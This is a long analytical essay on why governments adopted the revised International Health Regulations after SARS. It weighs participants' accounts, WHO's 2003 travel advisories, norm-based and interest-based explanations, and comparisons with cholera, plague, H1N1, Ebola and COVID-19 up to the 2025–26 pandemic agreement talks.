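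H5N1 aided the revision's adoption but did not cause it. It probably helped keep delegations working through the winter of 2004–05, when SARS alone might have begun to seem less urgent, and it is the most likely reason for the entry on influenza. The deadline was already set and most of the ideas were already on paper, so the revision would probably have passed without H5N1, though perhaps a year later.

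## Participants' testimony and studies of WHO: leadership, norms and interests

Few delegations explained on record why they accepted the new Regulations. Most of the direct evidence about their motives comes from people who ran the revision or chaired the talks. They gave their accounts years later, knowing that the effort had succeeded.

### The insiders' accounts

David Heymann, an American epidemiologist, took charge of WHO's new programme on emerging diseases in October 1995 and became responsible for the revision. He wanted a world that could detect and respond to a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours, and where it would be "expected and respected" for a government to report one despite the economic cost. He had to raise outside money for the work from the Canadian and British governments. In an interview for Kamradt-Scott's *The WHO Secretariat, Norm Entrepreneurship, and Global Disease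 Outbreak Control* (2010), Heymann blamed the delays on member states. He said his staff had published occasional reports and discussed the revision at the Assembly, but governments "never engaged in earnest until after the SARS outbreak".

Other members of the team blamed WHO itself. Johan Giesecke, who managed the project in 1999 and 2000, remembered "very mild" interest at the top of the Secretariat and almost no resources, because the planned tobacco treaty took them all. Mike Ryan, who ran outbreak response, agreed that the organisation was turning towards policy and health systems. Guénaël Rodier, who became the department's director in 2000, recalled that his staff put the earlier text aside and in effect "started from scratch", so some of the delay was the team's own decision, though probably a sensible one.

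Heymann's version suited him, since it made governments responsible for deadlines that his own programme had missed. Giesecke and Ryan were criticising their own organisation, which makes them somewhat easier to believe, although people who run small projects often feel neglected by their superiors. The accounts are compatible, and hardly anyone with power, in national capitals or at the top of WHO, seems to have cared much about the revision before 2003. Heymann's "never" is still too strong, because the governments on the Executive Board had set the 2005 date before WHO had any official report of the outbreak. Kamradt-Scott also co-wrote *Disease Diplomacy* (Davies and colleagues), which quotes the same interviews, so the testimony is not independent support for that book's theory.

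Whelan became chair of the working group in October 2004 knowing, by her own account, very little about the subject. She therefore had no missed deadlines to defend, but her knowledge of 2003 is second-hand. When she writes that it took SARS "to impart a sense of urgency", she is probably repeating what officials and delegates had told her. She saw the negotiation itself, and she attributes its success largely to the preparation.

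She thought a good text to work from was essential, and the Secretariat supplied one in January 2004. When the first session ended without an agreed draft, she wrote her compromise version with a small group of WHO officials, who tried out alternative wordings article by article. The Secretariat therefore helped produce both of the main texts that delegates worked from, which qualifies Hardiman's remark that member states took control of the draft.

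The deadline also helped. Delegates stopped just short of agreement in February 2005 and could have reopened every settled point in May. Whelan thinks they refrained partly because they expected the revision to stall indefinitely if it missed that month's Assembly. She doesn't think a deadline is enough by itself, since negotiators seldom agree when the deadline is false or they lack a shared objective. In these talks she found an "absolute common sense of purpose", which she considered exceptional for a binding agreement that touched so closely on sovereignty. It also helped that foreign ministries regarded WHO as a technical forum and mostly stayed out of the talks.

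She doubted that anyone could repeat this. "We can unite against the fear of the unknown", she writes, but a specific threat affects some countries more than others and may divide them. This seems inconsistent with the credit she gives SARS, a specific disease that did most of its damage in a few places. Perhaps SARS was less divisive because it was over when the talks began. Delegates were negotiating about some future outbreak, and no government knew whether it would be the source, a victim or a bystander. If they had met in April 2003, they might have spent their time arguing about Toronto and Hong Kong.

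Whelan gave this account in March 2007 at a symposium on health diplomacy in Geneva. As the chair of a successful negotiation, she had some reason to present it as unique, and she was generous to the officials who had worked for her. But she also included some less flattering details, such as an unnamed delegation's refusal to join the consensus on the last night.

The chair of the talks never mentions Brundtland or the travel advisories, though she would have been well placed to notice if WHO's boldness in 2003 had won governments over. She remembers governments' concern that any Director-General should use such authority "with prudence".

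### WHO's conduct in the spring of 2003

Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, had led WHO since 1998. WHO entered the crisis with better information than the Regulations provided for. In early January 2003 two internet-based services, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network and ProMED, carried reports of an unusual pneumonia in southern China. According to Davies and colleagues, the Secretariat responded with a formal request to the Chinese authorities, without success. That would be some weeks before the 10 February request that Fidler describes as the first. If Davies and colleagues are right, China ignored WHO for longer than Fidler's account suggests, and WHO also waited longer before speaking publicly.

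By the time of SARS, the outbreak network that WHO had been building since 1997 had about 120 partners. During the outbreak it linked laboratories, doctors and epidemiologists electronically while they worked out what caused the disease and how it spread. Rodier had earlier merged the team running the network with the team revising the Regulations, so the people drafting the new rules worked alongside those already collecting unofficial reports and checking them with governments.

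The alert of 12 March identified outbreaks in Guangdong, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In the next three days WHO received reports of possible cases in seven more countries, and Singapore asked for help isolating a doctor who was flying there from New York with suspected SARS. Brundtland issued the emergency travel advisory on 15 March. On 2 April she went further and advised people to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. By then the Secretariat had learned that China's health ministry was not using the standard definition of a SARS case and had not told provinces to report suspected cases to Beijing.

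The following day a WHO-led team began work in Guangdong, after weeks of waiting. The advisory may have led China to let the team in, but China could also have been about to do so anyway.

Fidler, in *SARS* (2004), calls the advisories "revolutionary" because WHO used independent power over its members without express authority in international law. Although WHO could not order China to open a hospital or forbid another country to close its border, it could speak to travellers, airlines and journalists, who did not need any government's permission to take its advice. An organisation with no means of enforcement could therefore act suddenly, and the governments concerned could do little except complain.

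Heymann defended the advisories as a way to restrain other governments. Some had already issued warnings for reasons that had little to do with medicine. One advised against travel to Vietnam because it could not guarantee flights home for citizens who fell ill there. A single WHO recommendation might at least replace these separate national warnings. The tourism figures for Singapore and Malaysia suggest that travellers did not make such fine distinctions, but Heymann could not have known this in March.

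WHO also used the advisories to reward openness. It issued none against Singapore or Vietnam, and Davies and colleagues report that the decision was partly political. The risk to health was low in both places, and officials also wanted to show that governments that disclosed their cases would escape the worst economic consequences. The incentive makes sense because it offered governments what the 1969 bargain had promised but failed to deliver. But a traveller reading the list would have assumed that it ranked places by danger, and a government left on it could reasonably ask whether WHO was judging the severity of its outbreak or its openness.

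Canada had reported its cases, but WHO still advised against travel to Toronto, over the protests of the city's mayor and the Canadian government, as Moon recounts in *Global health disruptors*. Canadian officials insisted that the advisory was mistaken. WHO could answer that the virus was still spreading in the city, but the case shows that reporting openly did not reliably protect a government from an advisory.

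### How far leadership explains the revision

Moon credits Brundtland with taking "considerable political risk" when she publicly called on China to be more open, and contrasts this with the greater deference to member states under Margaret Chan, who led WHO during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. The comparison is good evidence that the person in charge affected how WHO behaved in a crisis, but weaker evidence about the revision, because Brundtland's term ended in July 2003, sixteen months before the working group first met. Her successor, Lee Jong-wook, was in office when governments negotiated. Brundtland left behind the resolutions of May 2003 and an example of how a Director-General could act.

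The leadership explanation also fits poorly with the years before SARS. Brundtland had been in charge since 1998, Heymann had been working on the revision since 1995, and by 2002 their staff had written most of the proposals. If able leaders with a detailed plan were enough, governments should have engaged then. Giesecke's complaint suggests that the revision had low priority under Brundtland until the outbreak made it urgent for her as well. The Assembly also adopted the tobacco treaty in May 2003, so the revision lost its main competitor for staff and money at about the same time.

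A more modest version of the explanation, mostly about officials below the Director-General, holds up better. Heymann, Rodier, Ryan, Hardiman and others kept the work going when few people were interested, and they could give governments a full draft within eight months of the Assembly's request. A special envoy, the former European commissioner David Byrne, provided political help by visiting capitals between the sessions to keep governments engaged. Without their preparation, SARS might have led to a strong resolution followed by several more years of drafting. WHO's staff had much less influence over whether governments wanted an agreement.

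### Acting first and asking for authority later

If Brundtland had asked the Assembly in 2002 for the power to warn travellers away from a member state's largest city, governments would probably have refused or referred the idea to a committee. By the time delegates discussed the question in 2004, WHO had used that power, and the outbreak had ended without the catastrophe that many people feared. Kamradt-Scott (2015), in *Managing Global Health Security*, links the later growth in WHO's authority to its successful handling of SARS. Nobody can say how much the advisories contributed to that success, but delegates had at least seen them in use.

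The precedent also changed what would happen if the talks failed. Before 2003, a government that disliked WHO warnings could block the revision and expect none. Afterwards, it had to expect that a future Director-General would issue them anyway, without any procedure. Governments that resented the advisories therefore had a reason to want an agreed text, because only that could attach conditions to them. This is an inference about motives, but the 2004 consultations are consistent with it. Governments complained that WHO had prepared the advisories without enough transparency, yet Davies and colleagues found little opposition to letting the Director-General make technical recommendations on travel.

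It helped that few governments had suffered. WHO advised against travel to only a handful of places, and other governments received the warning without being harmed by it. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that when an international body seizes new powers in a crisis, the dispute is often less between the body and its members than between those who share in the authority or support its use and those who have to submit to it. In 2003 few had to submit, and two of those that did, Taiwan and Hong Kong, were not WHO members.

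WHO also chose its words carefully. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *China vs the WHO*, argues that WHO challenged the norm of sovereignty in practice but not in words. Brundtland never claimed a right to overrule a government, so other member states never had to say publicly whether she had one.

The timing of WHO's actions in 2003 was probably as important as their boldness, however, because a precedent doesn't change the law by itself. In 1970 WHO's Director-General broke the rules by announcing Guinea's cholera outbreak, and the rules stayed the same for 35 years. That announcement concerned one poor country and an old disease, and no general revision was under way. In 2003 WHO was already preparing a new text, and the Assembly met two months after the first alert.

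Governments then took back some of the powers WHO had assumed. The Secretariat's draft of January 2004 would have left temporary recommendations to the Director-General's discretion. Some governments objected that this might conflict with their rights under World Trade Organization agreements, which already govern health restrictions on trade. Others said that no international body should judge the measures a sovereign state chose for its own protection. In the adopted text the Director-General still makes the final decision, and Whelan thought there was "no realistic alternative". But the Director-General must first hear the expert committee, and must consult a government before using unofficial reports about its territory. Davies and colleagues suggest that such a detailed procedure may even leave a Director-General less free to announce an outbreak than Brundtland was in 2003.

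Some scholars see the result mainly as a gain in power for WHO. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, compare WHO in 2003 to a government that declares a state of emergency, suspends the usual limits on its authority and keeps some of the new powers afterwards. They warn of an "emergency trap", in which an organisation that can declare emergencies faces fewer obstacles to treating the next problem as one and has more reason to do so. Their example is the influenza pandemic of 2009, when WHO first used its new power. It acted on the advice of a committee whose membership it kept secret, and critics later accused it of overreacting. They recommend legal review and other institutional checks like those that constitutions place on governments.

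Kreuder-Sonnen later found the same pattern in the UN Security Council after the September 2001 attacks and in the European Central Bank during the euro crisis. He calls such episodes "authority leaps", as opposed to the slow "mission creep" by which bureaucracies usually grow. A leap is sudden and public, and the organisation justifies it as necessary. He argues that the new powers tend to become permanent.

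The comparison explains well why governments formalised a practice that many of them had reason to resent, but less well where the practice came from. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's *The WHO's new emergency powers* (2014) treats the travel warnings as a precedent for the new Regulations, although the Secretariat's paper of December 2000 had already described much the same course of action. In 2003 Brundtland was to some extent trying out a rule that her staff had drafted and governments had not yet accepted. The "leap" also shrank when it became law, because delegates added procedures that had not existed in the emergency.

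Rushton (2009), in *Global Governance Capacities in Health*, stresses this second point, describing the new Regulations as a compromise between effective disease control and the interests of the states that wrote them, in which those interests sometimes prevailed. He was answering Fidler, who had called SARS the first "post-Westphalian" pathogen. Fidler meant that it struck after public health had begun to move away from the older international order, in which only states make rules and none may interfere in another's affairs. He took the Assembly's approval of WHO's conduct in May 2003 as confirmation of "an entirely new governance context". But the Assembly had attached conditions to that approval, so Rushton's description seems more accurate.

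### Norms or interests

Scholars disagree mainly about what SARS changed in governments' thinking. Davies and colleagues believe the outbreak finally led governments to accept standards of conduct that the Secretariat had been promoting for years. They rely on Finnemore and Sikkink's model, which divides the life of a norm into three stages.

In the first stage of the model, people or organisations called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments of a new standard, usually because they believe in it. If enough governments are persuaded, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which the remaining governments adopt it largely for legitimacy and reputation. In the last stage, internalisation, the norm has become part of law and professional routine, and officials follow it out of habit. For the Regulations, the first stage runs from 1995 to 2003, with Heymann's team as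 the entrepreneurs. SARS triggers the tipping point, the negotiation is part of the cascade, and internalisation begins after the Regulations are adopted.

Fidler's "tipping point" is looser than the one in this model. He means that SARS turned a slow and obscure reform into an urgent one, which would be true whatever the governments' motives were. In the model, the term means that a critical mass of states had come to think openness was the right way to behave.

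Davies and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence for this. Almost every affected government reported its SARS cases although it had no duty to do so. In the 2004 consultations, governments that worried about the 24-hour deadline asked for help in meeting it and did not reject the principle of prompt reporting. No state wanted to be the one that made the deal fail.

Each of these observations has another possible explanation. A government with a frightening new disease in its hospitals had selfish reasons to report it, because it needed WHO's laboratories and advice and could not expect to keep the outbreak secret for long. The deadline was less settled than the book implies, since the chair's text of January 2005 still included 48 hours as an alternative. Negotiators are commonly reluctant to wreck an agreement in the last days of any negotiation.

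The argument is also ambiguous, because Davies and colleagues write that SARS "gave rise to (or laid bare)" the new expectations. If SARS only revealed them, most governments had already accepted the norm before 2003, and SARS was not the tipping point. That reading fits the widespread reporting during the outbreak, which began before anyone had time to learn its lessons, but it doesn't explain why the revision moved slowly before SARS.

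By contrast, Price-Smith's *Epidemic of Fear*, a chapter of the 2009 book *Contagion and Chaos*, attributes the revision to material interests, chiefly economic ones. He writes that SARS "directly induced" the revision and ended "a decade of dithering by member states" because it changed their calculation of what an epidemic could cost them. He thinks the outbreak did little to shift power from states to WHO, since governments can still hide figures.

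Price-Smith also rejects the idea that experts drove the reform. He argues that if scientists had persuaded governments, the Regulations would have changed before the epidemic. This is a strong argument about the reform's timing, and it applies to the Secretariat as much as to outside scientists. It doesn't work for the reform's content, because governments adopted many proposals that WHO's experts had written before SARS emerged. Price-Smith has less content to explain because he sees the revision as little more than a faster update of the list of reportable diseases.

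He also suggests that much of the leadership in improving disease surveillance worldwide came from American pressure. The United States did want better reporting, but it failed to get a separate article on deliberate releases, so its pressure can't have been decisive on every point.

Davies and colleagues reply that interests are not fixed. They accept that self-interest guided some governments, China above all, but say WHO changed how governments understood their interests. In 1994 a government might have thought it was in its interest to hide its own outbreaks and close its borders to those of other countries. Ten years later it might have thought that its safety depended on every other country's willingness to report, and that it had to report in return. The Secretariat had been making this same argument since the 1990s under the name "global health security".

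They support this well by pointing out that governments could have drawn more than one lesson from SARS. Health services stopped the disease with isolation and quarantine, and Price-Smith himself emphasises that sovereign states did this work. A government could have concluded that it needed tighter border checks and its own stock of medical supplies. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that treating disease as a security threat can make states see each other as rivals for scarce resources. A material interest in avoiding another SARS explains why governments wanted to act, but not why they chose common rules. That choice suggests that someone had already prepared the argument for such rules.

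The reply also brings the two sides closer together. Price-Smith writes in his conclusion that SARS reshaped the "beliefs, norms, motivations, and preferences" of people who lived through it. Davies and colleagues quote Byrne's statement that it is "in every country's best interest to collaborate", an appeal to interest. In both accounts, SARS changed governments' minds. They differ over whether the outbreak persuaded governments by itself or needed WHO to interpret it, and whether governments came to see reporting as right or only as useful.

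The adopted text somewhat supports the second answer. Governments were most willing to accept duties that protected them from one another, such as prompt reporting. They were much less willing to give up their freedom to impose travel and trade restrictions, or to let WHO teams enter without their consent. If they had accepted all the norms the Secretariat was promoting, they would be expected to have accepted these duties more equally.

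Governments' acceptance of the duty to build surveillance systems is weak evidence of conviction. They had five years to comply, could ask for two extensions of two years each, and could not be punished if they failed. The duty was expensive for poor countries, and Davies and colleagues argue that material calculation alone could not have led all of them to accept it, but these terms made it easy to agree.

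Better evidence would come from cases in which the two motives would have led governments to different positions. If interests explain support for strong rules, it should have been highest among governments that depended heavily on air travel and tourism, or that had neighbours with weak health services. If WHO's persuasion explains it, governments that had more contact with the Secretariat, for instance through its workshops and regional consultations, should have been more supportive, even if they had little to lose. A researcher could test this by comparing delegations' proposals in 2004, but the Secretariat's published summaries often don't name the countries.

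The instructions that governments sent to their delegations would be even more revealing. An official who writes privately that a responsible state reports its outbreaks probably means it, because there is no audience to impress. One who writes that the country cannot afford another such year, or must not look like China, is thinking about its interests. Concern about looking like China is awkward for both theories, because a reputation has material value but exists only if other governments already share a standard.

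Another way to test for a norm is to look at how states behaved after 2005. A norm can exist even if some states break it, and the evidence is whether those states feel obliged to give an excuse and whether others object. A government that reports an outbreak when it could have kept quiet, and expects to lose money by doing so, is stronger evidence for a norm than one that reports because the news is already out. The duty to avoid excessive travel and trade restrictions is a particularly hard test, since a government that closes its border can look protective at home while foreigners bear much of the cost. *The revised International Health Regulations* (Kamradt-Scott and Rushton, 2012) uses that duty to compare the new norms with how states behaved in the 2009 influenza pandemic.

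## Comparison with other outbreaks, from cholera in Peru to COVID-19

The worst outbreaks have not led to the biggest reforms of international health law, so fear and financial losses alone don't explain why governments rewrite it. AIDS and COVID-19 each killed thousands of times as many people as SARS, and several smaller epidemics seriously damaged poor countries, but governments replaced the whole text of the Regulations only after SARS.

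### Cholera, plague and the mandate of 1995

AIDS showed how little the three-disease list covered, but governments did not change it. The virus had spread for years before doctors recognised the disease in 1981, and infected people usually stayed well for years, so there was never a moment when governments had to act together. Many made their own border rules instead. From 1987 until 2010, for example, the United States barred most foreigners with HIV from entering.

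Cholera in Peru was a much more sudden shock. On 29 January 1991 the health ministry heard of a rise in severe diarrhoea north of Lima, and a field team identified cholera. The epidemic spread through South America and by September 1994 had killed 9,642 of about a million patients, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000). Within two weeks of the first cases the European Community had boycotted Peruvian fish, and it later banned all Peruvian imports. Argentina suspended a football match. WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) pointed out that nobody had ever documented a cholera outbreak caused by food imports, but the embargoes continued.

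Cholera cost Peru an estimated $770 million in trade in 1991 and another $150 million in tourism. Together, these losses were probably between 2% and 3% of the country's output at the time, a larger share than Hong Kong lost to SARS by later estimates. However, the Peruvian figures are early estimates, and similar early estimates for SARS proved too high. *The hidden cost of outbreaks*, an editorial in WHO's *Bulletin*, puts the combined loss for Peru and its neighbours at close to $1.5 billion.

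In September 1994 a hospital in Surat, in western India, admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonic plague, and two died within a day. Officials announced plague at once rather than wait a week for laboratory results, and as many as 500,000 people fled the area. India notified WHO, as the Regulations required. WHO asked other governments not to restrict travel or trade, but several stopped flights, Italy embargoed all Indian goods, and Bangladesh and three Gulf states stopped importing Indian food. Official reports counted 52 deaths, but an Indian institute later found that no case met WHO's laboratory standard for plague. Cash and Narasimhan contrast India's treatment with that of the United States, which had 14 confirmed cases that year.

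One estimate of India's losses is over $2 billion, somewhat above WHO's figure of $1.7 billion. Some of its supporting numbers are doubtful. The estimate includes a loss of at least 2.2 million tourists in one season, but India received fewer than two million foreign visitors in the whole of 1994. Even WHO's figure is about half a percent of India's output, close to what SARS cost China.

Peru and India had both reported their outbreaks, and both suffered for it. The obvious remedy was to restrain the countries that overreacted. The experts WHO consulted on the revision recommended that WHO be able to forbid extreme measures until a panel had approved them. Cash and Narasimhan also wanted a compensation fund, which the World Trade Organization would run on WHO's advice. Governments adopted neither idea. In 2005 they strengthened the duty to report, which protects countries from a neighbour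 that conceals an outbreak, as China did in 2003. They did much less for a country that reports an outbreak and is then shut out, as India was in 1994. This suggests that who suffers from an outbreak affects which reforms governments adopt. The countries that suffered in the early 1990s were poor, and the governments that had shut them out included most of the rich ones.

These outbreaks did have some effect, however, and help explain why the Assembly asked for a revision of the outdated rules in 1995, years before SARS. Cash and Narasimhan trace the surveillance initiatives of that period to cholera, HIV and tuberculosis, and to worry about Ebola and other diseases. At the session where it called for the revision, the Assembly also passed a resolution on new and re-emerging infections, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, dates to 12 May 1995.

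WHO officials also credit the Ebola outbreak in Kikwit, Zaire, which killed about 250 people. This is only partly convincing, because American health officials learned of the outbreak on 6 May, when the Assembly was already meeting, and the Executive Board normally prepares the Assembly's resolutions in January. Kikwit may have helped the resolution pass, but cholera and plague are more likely to have put the subject on the agenda.

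After that, the outbreaks brought no further progress. They had led to a mandate for reform but no text, little money and little interest from national governments. In 1999 WHO reprimanded its members for failing to deal with infectious diseases.

An outbreak of H5N1 influenza in Hong Kong in 1997 did not lead to reform, although it was a frightening virus in a rich city. It infected 18 people and killed six, and the authorities stopped it by slaughtering all the territory's chickens at the end of December. WHO finished its first full draft of new Regulations a few weeks later. Reform stalled because the draft relied on syndromes, which then failed in trials, and because the virus had hardly spread between people or left Hong Kong.

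### Influenza and Ebola under the new rules

The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic began in Mexico and the United States, reached most of the world within months, and probably killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. That is at least 190 times as many as SARS killed, though many people remember the pandemic as mild because governments had prepared for something worse.

Ebola in West Africa killed about 11,300 people between 2014 and 2016, almost all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Rich countries had only a handful of cases. The economic damage spread much further than the virus, and *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites an industry report that tourism fell steeply throughout Africa.

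WHO heard of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in March 2014 but declared an emergency only in August. Chen (2024), in *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations*, argues that WHO was nervous about declaring another emergency after critics accused it of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. This is plausible, but Chen gives little evidence for it and is careless with facts, placing the Ebola epidemic in "North Africa and Libya".

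Governments did not amend the regulations after either emergency. They reformed WHO's emergency department and began voluntary reviews of one another's readiness. According to Think Global Health, an online health policy magazine, some people argued for amendments, but this often raised fears that negotiators would weaken the best parts of the 2005 text, such as WHO's right to use unofficial reports. In 2003 reformers had little to lose by reopening the rules, because the 1969 text was nearly useless. By 2009 they had a text worth protecting, so the same alarm would have been a weaker reason to renegotiate.

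The one notable agreement of these years came from a dispute over virus samples, not from a large outbreak. In 2006 Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 samples, objecting that companies elsewhere would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not get. Others needed the samples, so withholding them gave Indonesia leverage, and in 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework for sharing influenza viruses and the resulting vaccines.

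### The amendments after COVID-19

COVID-19 was a far larger shock on almost any measure. Governments reported more than 7 million deaths, but the true toll was much higher. Third World Network's *The Road to IHR Reform* (2026) cites an estimate of 18.2 million excess deaths by 2021. World output fell by about 3% in 2020. Rich countries also suffered badly, and many governments closed their borders against WHO's advice.

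An independent panel recommended a new treaty in May 2021, and in December WHO's members agreed to negotiate one. They also decided to amend the Regulations, initially at the initiative of the United States. The Executive Board ruled out renegotiating the whole text. Sixteen members submitted proposals, four of them on behalf of entire regions. Rich countries mostly asked for better sharing of information, while developing countries asked for better access to vaccines and other medical products. The second demand is understandable, since by October 2021 high-income countries had vaccinated 68% of their people and low-income countries 2.31%.

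The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. That was more than four years after the pandemic began, compared with a little over two years for SARS. Counted from the Assembly's instruction to negotiate, though, it took two years, compared with ten for the 2005 text. The main changes are these:

- The Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency", a more serious class of public health emergency of international concern.
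- Each government names a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations.
- A committee of the member governments meets every two years to help with implementation, but it cannot punish anyone.
- Equity and solidarity become principles of the Regulations. WHO and governments take on duties to improve access to medical products, and a new mechanism is supposed to help poor countries find money.

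Think Global Health argues that these changes amount to little. Declaring a pandemic emergency gives the Director-General no new authority and governments no new duties. WHO had already declared emergencies over H1N1 and COVID-19 and called both of them pandemics. The financial mechanism doesn't oblige any rich country to pay, and the committee joins a long list of bodies that have already reviewed the Regulations.

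Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, disagrees. It sees access to medicines shifting from charity to a binding obligation. Kamin-Friedman, Davidovitch and colleagues (2025), in *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*, also value the provisions on access, and they think the new committee could help governments rely on one another.

The two camps disagree more about the value of the wording than about what it says. Third World Network concedes that phrases such as "subject to applicable law and available resources" weaken some of the new duties. Think Global Health has the better case on what a government must now do differently. A vague principle can still be useful if a poor country cites it in the next negotiation, but nobody can yet tell whether that will happen.

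Limited amendments do not necessarily mean that the reform failed. Think Global Health points out that governments kept WHO's existing powers while many politicians were complaining about lost sovereignty. Governments may have changed little partly because the 2005 text already contained much of what they wanted.

The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025, but not for the 11 states that had rejected them. Some of these states, including Germany and Brazil, needed time for approval at home. The United States, which had started the process and which Think Global Health had called its winner, rejected the amendments in July 2025 under a new president.

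### The pandemic agreement and the American withdrawal

The second negotiation produced a treaty, which WHO calls the world's first pandemic agreement. The Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to California Insider. The United States sent no delegation. Unlike the Regulations, the agreement needs ratification, and it can't take effect until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits.

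Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and companies that used them would share some of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Negotiators had been unable to agree on this since July 2025, Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The African governments want countries or regions to keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting the terms for using the data and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

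Companies may be able to find the sequence elsewhere, which would leave them little reason to sign a contract. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding a sequence is not the same as having lawful, traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster "when they can see what comes back". This explains why countries with pathogens want contracts, but not why a company would need one.

A seventh round of pandemic treaty talks ended in July 2026 without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). When the next round opened in September, nearly every regional bloc that spoke called for contracts, according to Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026). The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had just warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic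 Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, 2026).

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, gives a calmer picture of the same round. Delegates had still not agreed on which pathogens the system should cover or which laboratories and databases should take part, but they said their positions were getting closer. In mid-November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments said they would finish the annex for the Assembly of May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

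Meanwhile WHO lost its largest contributor, the United States. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and his administration declared it complete on 22 January 2026. The CDC announcement, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), blames WHO's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic that arose out of Wuhan, China", and says WHO failed to show independence from its members' political influence.

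The United States left $278 million in dues unpaid, and WHO says its withdrawal is not complete until the country pays, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. Experts cited in FactCheck.org's *Q&A on Trump’s Impending Exit from the World Health Organization* (2025) consider the departure unlawful, but only Congress could stop it.

WHO has cut its basic budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to Lin (2026) in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) points out that China now pays the largest assessed contribution, but its voluntary donations were low in 2025.

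In 2005, after SARS, China and the United States adopted the same revision of the International Health Regulations. The United States left the World Health Organization after COVID-19 and named the outbreak in China among its reasons. The pandemic was not the only cause, since the president who ordered the withdrawal was also hostile to several other international bodies.

### Nine outbreaks compared

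The table sets SARS beside the other eight outbreaks. "Draft ready" means that WHO had worked-out proposals for new rules when the outbreak began.

| Outbreak | Deaths | Losses | Rich states hit | Speed of spread | Visible concealment | Successful containment | Draft ready | Blame between great powers | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, from 1981 | Over 40 million | Very large, over decades | Yes | Slow | Some denial | No | No | Some, in Soviet propaganda | None in the Regulations |
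| Cholera, Peru and region, 1991 | 9,642 by 1994 | About $1.5 billion | No | Months | No | No | No | No | Helped to open the revision |
| Plague, Surat, 1994 | 52, none confirmed | $1.7 to $2 billion | No | Little spread | No | Yes | No | No | Helped to open the revision |
| Ebola, Kikwit, 1995 | About 250 | Unclear | No | Local | No | Yes | No | No | May have helped the 1995 vote |
| H5N1, Hong Kong, 1997 | 6 | Mostly poultry | One rich city | Hardly any between people | No | Yes | Yes, but unworkable | No | None |
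| SARS, 2003 | 774 | About $13 billion in four Asian economies | Yes | Weeks | Yes | Yes, within months | Yes, but no full text | Little | New Regulations, 2005 |
| H1N1, 2009 | Perhaps 150,000 to 575,000 | Mexican tourism and pork, among others | Yes | Weeks | No | No, but mild | No | No | No amendment |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014 | About 11,300 | Severe in three poor states | A few cases | Months | Some early understatement | Yes, after two years | No | Little | No amendment |
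| COVID-19, from 2019 | Over 7 million reported | About 3% of world output in 2020 | Yes, severely | Weeks | Yes | No | No | Severe | Amendments, 2024; agreement, 2025, not in force |

Several entries are matters of judgment. The reviews after H1N1 and Ebola produced recommendations rather than treaty language, and governments did not start negotiating from an agreed set of them. A reader could still argue that the reviews gave governments ready proposals in 2020.

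### Policy windows and focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon studied why some subjects suddenly get serious attention from a government. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, he describes three mostly independent processes. People come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of a crisis or a change in the statistics. Specialists work on proposals, often for years, and drop those that are impractical or unacceptable. Politics changes with elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests.

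A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change briefly makes action possible. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs then try to attach a proposal they already have to the current problem. If they have none, people usually lose interest before anyone can write one.

In the early 1990s, cholera and plague made governments see a problem, but nobody had new rules to offer, so the World Health Assembly could only ask WHO to write some. A draft was nearly ready in 1997, but it was impractical. By 2003 the WHO Secretariat had workable proposals, people to promote them and a date for the vote, and SARS made reform urgent.

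Kingdon's account fits COVID-19 less neatly. Nobody doubted there was a problem, and many proposals soon appeared, so anyone applying the theory has to blame mostly politics. That may well be right, but politics is the vaguest of the three processes, and any failed reform can be blamed on it afterward. Kingdon also developed the theory by studying a single national government. WHO has more than 190 member states, each with its own politics, and a negotiation by consensus needs tolerable political conditions in almost all of them at once.

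Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, concentrates on the events. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. His cases include the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued about an oil spill law for more than a decade, and it passed one in 1990.

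SARS fits this definition quite well, at least for governments outside China. It hit a few cities hard, and everyone else could imagine being next. AIDS was too slow to fit. COVID-19 was sudden, but it hurt nearly everybody, so few governments were unharmed and able to discuss the lessons calmly. Countries should have been designing rules, but they were competing for masks and vaccines.

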